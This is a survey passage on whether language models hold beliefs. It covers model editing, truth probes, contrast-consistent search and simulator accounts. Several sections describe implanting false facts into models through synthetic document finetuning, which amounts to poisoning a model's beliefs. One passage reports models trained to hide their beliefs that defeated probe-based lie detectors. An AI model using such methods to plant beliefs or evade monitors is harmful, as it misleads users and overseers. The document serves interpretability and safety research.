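If these answers expressed a connected set of beliefs, we would expect the graph's arrows to join related claims. The researchers inspected parts of the graph and found no such pattern, and they describe the arrows as essentially random. In one case, changing the model's answer about which album the song "Hot Right Now" is on also changed its answers about when the singer Bessie Smith died and who wrote *Despicable Me 2*.

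The researchers also measured transitivity. If editing A changes B, and editing B changes C, then editing A should usually change C. This held for 66.6% of such chains on FEVER and 24.4% on LeapOfThought. A perfectly consistent model could still score below 100%. Suppose a lamp is unplugged, and editing "the lamp is plugged in" to true makes the model accept "the lamp is on". Editing "the lamp is in the garage" to true might make the model accept that the lamp is plugged in but has no power, so the model would still reject "the lamp is on".

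The FEVER figure is far above the 1.7% expected if the arrows were placed evenly at random, but this may not mean that the links between answers are logical. More than a thousand different edits changed some answers, and a chain that ends in one of these answers is likely to be transitive whether or not its links make sense.

The graph also records only whether an answer changed, not how much its probability changed. An edit that lowers the model's confidence in a claim from 51% to 49% produces an arrow, while one that lowers it from 99% to 60% does not. And because each edit changes weights that the model uses for many questions, some arrows may be side effects of the editing method rather than signs of a connection in the model.

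### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

The viper test assumes that being a vertebrate has no bearing on being venomous. In their later work, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out that such assumptions are doubtful. If we learn that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, we should change our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much. So the researchers built an artificial world in which the correct change is known exactly.

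They took names and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some facts depend on others. In this world, a person's place of study affects their likely occupation, and their birthplace affects their likely citizenship. The researchers generated text containing 100,000 true facts and some false sentences as noise, then trained a small model with 83 million parameters on it from scratch. The model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

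They then worked out what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after reading the same text. This reasoner counts sentences. Its probability that someone studied at university x is

P(x) = (1 + sentences that say x) / (number of possible answers + all sentences about where the person studied)

and its probability for an occupation is

P(occupation) = sum over universities of P(occupation | university) × P(university)

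Suppose there are only two universities, and someone went to the first according to seven sentences and to the second according to one. The reasoner gives the two universities probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If 10% of the first university's graduates and 70% of the second's are politicians, the probability that this person is a politician is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22.

The reasoner treats an edit as a batch of new sentences. In this example, 150 more sentences containing "second university" would raise its probability to 95%, and the probability that the person is a politician would rise to 67%. A well-edited language model should therefore raise its probability for "politician" from about 22% to about 67%, and it would be wrong to either stay at 22% or jump to 100%.

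The researchers made 5,000 edits using a small amount of further training, which performs about as well as more specialised methods. The table shows the cases where the edit should have changed the answer about a dependent fact. Accuracy is how often the model's answer matched the reasoner's, and error is the average gap between their probabilities.

| Question | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Error before | Error after |
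|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same kind of fact as the edit, about another subject | 91 | 90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent fact about another subject | 98 | 98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits changed the target answer and did little harm to answers about other subjects, but they almost never carried over to the dependent fact. One edit changed the model's answer about which university Grace Stone Coates attended. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this inference. It didn't even accept the new sentence about her university when "is true" followed it.

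The edit in this experiment showed that the model's answer about occupation did not depend on its answer about university. Questions alone could not have revealed this. Before the edit, the model usually got both answers right, so an examiner might have concluded that it understood how they were connected.

However, the 1% figure probably makes the model look less reasonable than it was. Under the formula above, the ideal reasoner infers a person's occupation from their university alone, but the training text also stated occupations directly. Someone who had read many times that Coates was a producer might sensibly go on believing it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. The model was also too small to learn what words like "not" and "and" mean, so its logical errors were large even before the edits. The researchers accept that a larger model might do better.

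Other researchers have found similar failures in ordinary language models. Zhong and colleagues (2023) and Cohen and colleagues (2024), both cited by Hase and colleagues, tested these "ripple effects" on consequences that follow from an edit with certainty.

### Why an edit can fail

When an edit does not spread, the cause may be the editing method. To teach a model that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*, an editor typically takes a few training steps that make those words more likely after a prompt about the album. Hase and colleagues see no strong reason to expect this to make the model revise its beliefs rationally. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text and post-training a fixed set of human ratings, so neither requires a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes.

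The model may also be the cause. It may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent however carefully someone edits it, or it may be an agent simulator or a database and have no beliefs of its own to edit.

Sometimes the test is flawed because the edit doesn't determine exactly which other answers should change. If an edit teaches a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, so a model that keeps calling Obama American has not clearly failed.

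A single poor score is compatible with all of these explanations. Researchers can rule some out by trying several methods on the same model and fact. If one method succeeds where another fails, the model can hold the new belief, and the failure came from the other method.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts: generality (whether the model uses the fact in related tasks), robustness (whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument) and internal similarity (whether the model represents the fact internally as it represents things it already treats as true).

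The researchers implanted 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
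| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. This makes the fact's consequences clearer. For example, the description can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length if gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The researchers used three methods to implant the false facts. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions to place before the conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective one. The editing method AlphaEdit treats part of the network as a store that links subjects to facts, and rewrites individual links. For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that supported the false fact. The researchers trained the target model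 on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

#### Generality

One of the false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would use it, the researchers asked for things like code for a smart oven, advice on safety rules in commercial bakeries and an estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance costs. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

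Prompting and SDF both did well, except on the egregious facts. In some cases the effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF also worked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

AlphaEdit usually failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because it is designed for simple links, such as France and its capital, and the researchers had to break each description into single sentences. SDF also used about 20 million tokens of text per fact, but giving AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each sentence did not consistently help.

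#### Robustness

Prompting and SDF produced different results when the researchers challenged the model. One false fact was that Kansas voters passed an amendment in 2022 that removed abortion rights from the state constitution, when in fact they rejected it. The researchers told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then gave the true result, while the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%.

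SDF models also kept asserting most of their false facts through four rounds of argument with another model, and often argued that the other model was wrong. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen model that reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering switched between the true and false versions in at most 10% of cases.

Detailed evidence was more effective. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, the SDF models' belief in the false facts dropped substantially. This doesn't show that their belief was shallow, since a sensible person would also respond to good evidence. False search results swayed the original model just as easily in the other direction.

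The researchers also told an unmodified model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on ordinary questions but much worse when they asked it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Questions and paraphrases alone might therefore fail to distinguish a model that is pretending from one with an implanted belief, but asking the model to scrutinise its reasoning can help.

#### The gravity case

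SDF was least effective for egregiously false claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false.

Testing the model only on physics problems would suggest that it believed the false law, while asking it only for a critique would suggest that it did not. The hint in the critique request that something is wrong cannot fully explain this difference, because SDF models given the same request usually missed the more plausible falsehoods. A better explanation is that the model still had the true law available and the task determined which law it used. If we accept Davidson's idea that people can keep contradictory beliefs apart, we could say that the model believed both laws. Under a stricter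 definition such as belief+, it fully believed neither.

The model's resistance to the false law may itself be evidence of belief. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues cite the philosophers Quine and Ullian, who describe beliefs as a web in which those at the centre are harder to overturn than those at the edges. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that the lower the probability the original model assigned to a false fact, the harder the fact was to implant. This probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in most of their measures. So an edit can also fail because the model already has a firm belief that conflicts with it.

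#### Internal similarity

The researchers trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false, except for the egregious facts. Prompting produced this result even though its effects broke down when the model was challenged, so a probe of this kind can miss a difference that shows up in behaviour.

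The researchers trained a stricter probe specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, and it detected most of the falsehoods. It missed all the SDF facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. But the model may still believe a fact that the probe detects. The synthetic documents used words that express surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on traces of this.

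#### How the documents change the model

Slocum and colleagues also varied the diversity of the training documents while keeping their number at 40,000. The documents ranged from paraphrases of a single description to texts written for many different purposes. Greater diversity hardly affected the answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to use the fact in related tasks. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim reliably without learning to apply it, which is a good reason to test belief with questions about consequences as well as paraphrases.

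Other results suggest that the model was not weighing the documents as evidence. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions or removing all signs of authority made little difference. The model still absorbed the more plausible facts even when every document began with a warning that it was false. The warning reduced belief only in the egregious facts, although the model could easily recognise that the documents were untrustworthy when asked.

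A person who read such a warning would be unlikely to believe what followed. SDF can therefore give a model something that behaves like a belief, but the model does not acquire it by rationally revising its other beliefs. This supports Hase and colleagues' doubt that further training uses any ability a model may have to revise its beliefs.

### Making a model believe whatever the prompt states

SDF requires a new round of training for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different false facts, with each document preceded by the relevant fact in the tag. They then tested it on false facts it had not seen in training.

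Their main measure counts a response as showing belief only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. In one test, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, took the year to be 2023 and answered 28. The original model sometimes acted on a fact in the tag, but it then almost always mentioned where the fact came from.

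On simple questions, this belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time but did so without mentioning the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so most of its apparent belief was following the tag.

The smaller model came close to SDF on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, but it was easier to argue out of a false fact. In a separate test, it still asserted the fact after two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

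Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the facts without mentioning the tag, which raised its scores further. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model may simply have learned not to mention the tag. The problem applies to any behavioural test of belief that developers also use as a training target.

They therefore used a method that translates the network's intermediate activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". When the original model had just read a false fact in the tag, an average of 0.53 of the top ten words were of this kind, compared with 0.01 for a true fact. In the trained model, the figure was about 0.01 for both. This suggests that the trained model no longer represented the facts as false.

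But the training had also weakened this signal outside the tag. For a separate set of false statements placed in the prompt without a tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. A low count is therefore weaker evidence of belief in a trained model. Before the extra reward, the count also did not predict which facts the model would defend (the correlation was 0.03).

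The study also found that, as a side effect, SDF made models more likely to rate invented things as real. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including some they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. The original model gave these made-up things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. After SDF on a single unrelated false fact, the average was 34%, compared with 12% for the model trained to use the tag. Confidence in real things hardly changed.

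Slocum and colleagues found a different side effect. After basic SDF, a model that had learned a false fact about a drug for motor neurone disease might bring up the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data and starting each synthetic document with a tag reduced this but did not eliminate it. SDF is better than the other methods at changing the answers that follow from a new belief, but it also changes some unrelated answers.

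## Looking for consistency inside the network

In editing experiments, researchers mostly judge a model's beliefs by its answers. They can also probe its activations for signs that it represents a statement as true, as Slocum and colleagues did with implanted facts.

### How a probe works

The simplest way to train a probe starts with statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". Researchers run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, or stage of the computation. They usually use the last word's activations because information in most current models flows only forwards through the text, so the activations for earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.

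A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the number is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The probe's input is the activations, not the text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes a claim.

A model's answer may repeat a common misconception or what people want to hear, which is one reason to look past it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), probes can read a statement's truth from the early to middle layers, but in later layers that information is either lost or harder for a linear probe to separate. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean the model failed to distinguish true from false.

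But a successful probe doesn't show that its labels reflect the model's beliefs. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts depend entirely on his uncle's advice, but they aren't what his uncle believes. Similarly, a probe can derive correct labels from a model's activations even if those labels play no part in producing the model's output.

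A complex probe might even compute the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gives to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, and a more complex attention probe was right 88% of the time. As a control, the researchers trained the attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28%, no better than chance. They take this as evidence that the probe normally reads out information already in the model. The control is weak, though, because training on random labels would not teach a probe to compute answers either.

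### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are a problem if people don't know the right answers or are wrong about them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
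2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations.
3. From each set of activations, subtract the average for all texts with the same ending. Otherwise, the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the one between the words "Yes" and "No".
4. Train a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability p₊ of being true and the "No" text a probability p₋. The training minimises the average over all questions of

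loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could answer 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. These are the losses for some possible outputs:

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
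| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

CCS answers a question by averaging p₊ and 1 − p₋. If p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so CCS could not score below 50% in their tests. The outputs also aren't credences because, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe can always reduce its loss by changing its outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is.

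Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions, including whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. They averaged the results for five models, leaving out a sixth whose developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for ordinary prompting, or 67.2% after a correction for the models' tendency to favour one answer. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

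The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions and wrong answers. This did little to reduce most models' accuracy. The accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that UnifiedQA still represented correct answers internally when it gave wrong ones. But the drop may have come from the unusual form of the prompt, because the models behaved in much the same way when the answers at the start were correct.

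An early result also suggested that consistency contributed little to CCS's score. The researchers tried a simpler method that ignores the loss above. It takes the difference between the two sets of activations for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This method scored 70.1%, about one point less than CCS.

### Why consistency does not single out truth

CCS could identify a model's knowledge only if few features other than truth satisfied its condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy it perfectly. Take, for example, whether the question contains the letter z:

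1. If the question contains a z, let the probe give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text. If it doesn't, let the probe give 0 and 1.
2. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero.
3. One of the outputs is always 0, so the second term is zero too.
4. The loss can't be less than zero, so no probe can do better, not even one that tracks truth perfectly.

This probe would answer that zebras are fish and that cats are not mammals.

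A second proof covers real probes, whose outputs are never exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 for some question. Subtracting each output from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so it is still 0.1 away from 1. The second term also stays the same, provided it treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0, a small correction the researchers make to the original formula. Someone could therefore make any probe sort questions in any way, with no change in the loss, by reversing its answers to selected questions.

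The proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to detect the letter z from the activations. The feature CCS finds depends on which one stands out most in the activations, and that could still be truth.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes then sorted the prompts perfectly by this word and did no better than chance at classifying whether the review was positive.

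In a more realistic version, the researchers added the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompt, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again choosing the opinion at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They may have done this just by checking whether the same word appeared in her opinion and at the end of the text.

That explanation doesn't fit another experiment, in which the task was to name the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer if the topic is a company. It didn't include her answer about the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random weights they started with. The effect didn't appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, a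 smaller model trained to follow instructions.

Adding more conditions, such as agreement across paraphrases, would exclude features like the letter z. But it might not exclude the beliefs of a character like Alice, which can be as coherent as anyone's. One of CCS's inventors has suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

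There is evidence that models represent other people's beliefs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Probes on some heads identified what a story's protagonist believed with more than 75% accuracy, including in stories where the protagonist was wrong.

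Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied a simpler case. If a model is told that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, it can answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. They report that both colours use the same slot, and they trace the separation to how the network routes information. If so, a probe that reads the slot may detect a colour without showing whether it is the cup's real colour or the one Anna believes it to be.

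### Statements containing "not"

Labels don't guarantee that a probe will detect truth either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on activations from a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters, using labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data. With activations from the fourth-to-last layer, accuracy was 82% for scientific facts and 77% for companies.

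They then added "not" to some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37% for scientific facts and 46% for companies, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18% on the scientific facts, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it.

The researchers trained new probes on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other subject. Accuracy on the negated test statements rose only slightly, to 57% for scientific facts and 63% for companies. The probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not elsewhere.

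On the same material, CCS probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Most of them had learned which sentences contained a negation. In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for positive sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. These add up to almost exactly 1, so the probe was almost perfectly consistent, but its outputs barely indicated which sentences were true. Subtracting the averages should have hidden the difference between positive and negated sentences, but it didn't here.

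Later probes handle negation much better. In *Truth is universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) designed a probe with this failure in mind. It classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and more complex, realistic lies with 95%. The 2023 failures were therefore at least partly due to the probes, and don't show that models lack a consistent representation of truth.

A probe that detects one kind of falsehood may still miss another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of four lie detectors, including two probes, on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. But the probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hide what they believed, even though the models' written reasoning confirmed the hidden beliefs.

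### How a probe responds to context

A believer should take relevant information into account and ignore the rest. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes' outputs follow this pattern. For example, they put the premise "December is during the winter for New York" before the statement "In New York, days are shortest in December", and either affirmed or denied the premise. In other versions, they replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters.

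They distinguish three kinds of belief that a probe might measure. A prior belief doesn't depend on the premise. A conditional belief takes the premise for granted, so affirming it should make the statement about short days more likely, and denying it should not. The third kind depends on the model's own judgement of whether the premise is true, so whether the text affirms or denies the premise should make no difference.

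The table gives the average outputs of two probes for Llama 2 7B on school science questions. The researchers trained both with labels, one on statements alone and the other on statements that followed an affirmed premise.

| Statement and premise | Probe trained without premises | Probe trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Premise supports the statement, affirmed | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Premise supports the statement, denied | 0.59 | 0.60 |
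| No premise (average over all statements) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Premise contradicts the statement, denied | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Premise contradicts the statement, affirmed | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The probes' outputs moved in the right direction when the text affirmed a premise, even for the probe trained without premises, so that probe was measuring more than prior beliefs. But irrelevant text also had a large effect. Random characters changed that probe's output by about as much, on average, as the real premise did. For the probe trained with premises, random characters had about half the effect of the real premise.

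The probes also handled denials poorly. In another set of questions, the text describes a picture that the model can't see. For example, if "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes the picture, then "The children are wet" is true. For statements like the second one, a probe trained with affirmed descriptions had an average output of 0.90 when the text called the description correct, 0.81 when the text called it incorrect, and 0.51 when there was no description. Learning that a description is wrong shouldn't make anyone more confident of what follows from it, so the probe's output fits none of the three kinds of belief. However, the probe's training included no denied descriptions, so the fault may lie with the probe and not the model.

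### How the labels change the result

Anyone who trains a probe with labels must also decide how to treat statements that are neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of these statements in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. Some were about things they had invented, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and others came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean".

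They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one kind of statement into the "true" group, retrained the probe and counted how many actually true statements it no longer classified as true. As a control, they did the same with random numbers in place of activations. In a version without probes, they put 100 of the invented or fictional statements before a question and recorded whether the model stopped calling a true statement true.

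The table gives the share of all true statements that lost their "true" verdict, in percent, across 16 models.

| Subject | Probe: invented | Probe: fictional | Probe: random numbers | Prompt: invented | Prompt: fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Uses of medicines | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Definitions of words | 32.7 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

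Invented statements were more disruptive than fictional ones in every case. Dies and colleagues conclude that models' judgements of truth are less stable when the added material is unfamiliar. They also found that invented statements produced activations closer to those for factual statements than fictional statements did.

The percentages in the table understate some of the changes, because only a statement initially judged true can stop being judged true. Of the word definitions that the first probe classified as true, 47% were no longer classified as true after the labels were changed. In the prompt test with invented statements, the models stopped accepting 59% of the true statements about cities that they had initially accepted.

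However, the two tests measure different things. A new prompt changes the model's activations and may change what it treats as true. In the probe test, only the labels changed, while the model and its activations stayed the same. The 32.7% therefore means that where a probe separates true statements from the rest depends heavily on which other statements its trainers group with the true ones, not that models gave up a third of their beliefs about words.

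The number of relabelled statements may also matter. The word definitions included 3,500 invented statements and 2,469 true ones, but true statements outnumbered invented ones in the other two subjects. The number can't be the whole explanation, since 2,448 fictional definitions had a much smaller effect.

### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a probe finds by steering the model, which means shifting its activations in the direction the probe associates with "true" or "false". Schouten and colleagues did this in Llama 2 13B, moving the activations for a premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 while the text still affirmed it. Statements that followed from the premise then became up to about ten percentage points less likely, and statements that the premise contradicted became more likely.

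This resembles a temporary edit to a belief, with no change to the model's weights. Its effect on related statements suggests that the network uses the truth of one sentence to compute the truth of the next. But the researchers measured the effect with the same probe direction they had used for steering, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's answers would have changed.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, also looked at behaviour. They tested for all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), with linear probes on single attention heads and on the main stream of activations through the network. Large models separated true statements from false ones well. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. The truth direction was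 consistent across subjects when the training data was diverse, so the uniformity result depends partly on the data used to train the probe.

The results were particularly good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts, which treat a belief as a state that plays the right role in a system. Steering tests that role directly. Like editing, it can show whether one answer depends on another, which asking questions alone can't.

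Steering alone doesn't show whose belief a representation expresses. A model that predicts what Alice will say also has to use a representation of her opinion, so shifting that representation would change the model's output too. Researchers could distinguish the model's own belief from its representation of someone else's by checking which answers change. In the cup example, shifting the model's own belief about the colour should change its answer about the cup but not its answer about Anna.

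## What inconsistency shows: a poor believer, a simulator or a database

Suppose a model says during a physics quiz that light needs no medium to travel through. In a conversation about Victorian science, it says that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium that physicists rejected more than a century ago. These answers conflict, so the model fails a consistency test. The failure could show different things about belief, depending on why the answers differ.

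### Three explanations

In their 2024 paper on model editing, Hase and colleagues raised the possibility that a model could be an agent, an agent simulator or a database. We would expect contradictions at different times depending on which it is.

If the model is an agent, it has a view about the aether but sometimes fails to recall it or to reason from it properly. Its contradictions should then look like mistakes, more common on hard questions and otherwise more or less random.

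In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) defends the simulator explanation. A model trained on many people's writing learns to infer what kind of author produced a text and to continue it as that author would. The second conversation implies a Victorian speaker, who would have believed in the aether. The model's answers should therefore change with the implied speaker but agree with each other while the speaker stays the same. If the people who wrote the training text had incompatible beliefs, Andreas sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything, and attributes beliefs only to the speakers it models.

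If the model is a database, its answers should vary with the kind of source text that the question resembles. It would give a modern textbook's answer to a question worded like one, but repeat what lecturers said in the 1880s if the question were worded like a lecture from that time. Hase and colleagues hold a database's builders responsible for its contradictions, but that doesn't distinguish a database from an agent, since a company that trains a careless believer is also responsible for its contradictions.

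Andreas tested the simulator explanation with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including propositions that contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles with no author labels. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A probe on the network's internal state early in an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind, 89% of its output fitted that kind.

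Taken together, the generated articles were full of contradictions, but about two-thirds were coherent on their own. This doesn't distinguish a simulator from a database, because each source text had a single author. The two would differ on questions that no source covers. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by introducing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone has written such a text, so continuing it plausibly requires working out what else its author would believe.

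### Models that don't settle on a secret

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the simulator explanation with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. If a model is the one answering and the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. But if the guesser asks it to generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that also fits, because it had never chosen one. Shanahan and colleagues think the model likewise keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation goes on, rather than committing to one in advance.

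Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested this by giving models ten numbers or ten things and telling them to choose one secretly. A second model asked the questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that the question did not affect the game. The table gives the results for models that did not reason before answering.

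| Model | Turns on which the choice changed, numbers (%) | Turns on which the choice changed, things (%) | Games with contradictory answers, numbers (%) | Games with contradictory answers, things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 11 | 43 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38 | 38 | 81 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 12 | 0 | 3 |

These models changed their choice at least once in 95% to 100% of games. Luo and colleagues used deterministic decoding, so random sampling can't explain the changes. GPT-4o never contradicted itself, but the number it chose changed on 43% of turns. An examiner who saw only its yes-or-no answers might have concluded that it had settled on a number.

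Training improved one kind of consistency with little or no effect on the other. When Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to stay close to its first choice, it changed its choice on 14% of turns instead of 37%, but every game still contained a contradiction. A different training objective reduced the share of games with contradictions to 14% but barely affected how often the model changed its choice.

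The rules of the game may explain some of these failures. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with no private memory cannot keep an arbitrary secret. Suppose the model is hosting a game of hangman and the letters so far are C, A and a blank. The player guesses T. The right reply is yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "car". But the model has only the visible conversation, which is the same in both cases, because any private reasoning in which it chose a word is normally deleted before the next turn. Letting the model keep private notes between turns restored its consistency.

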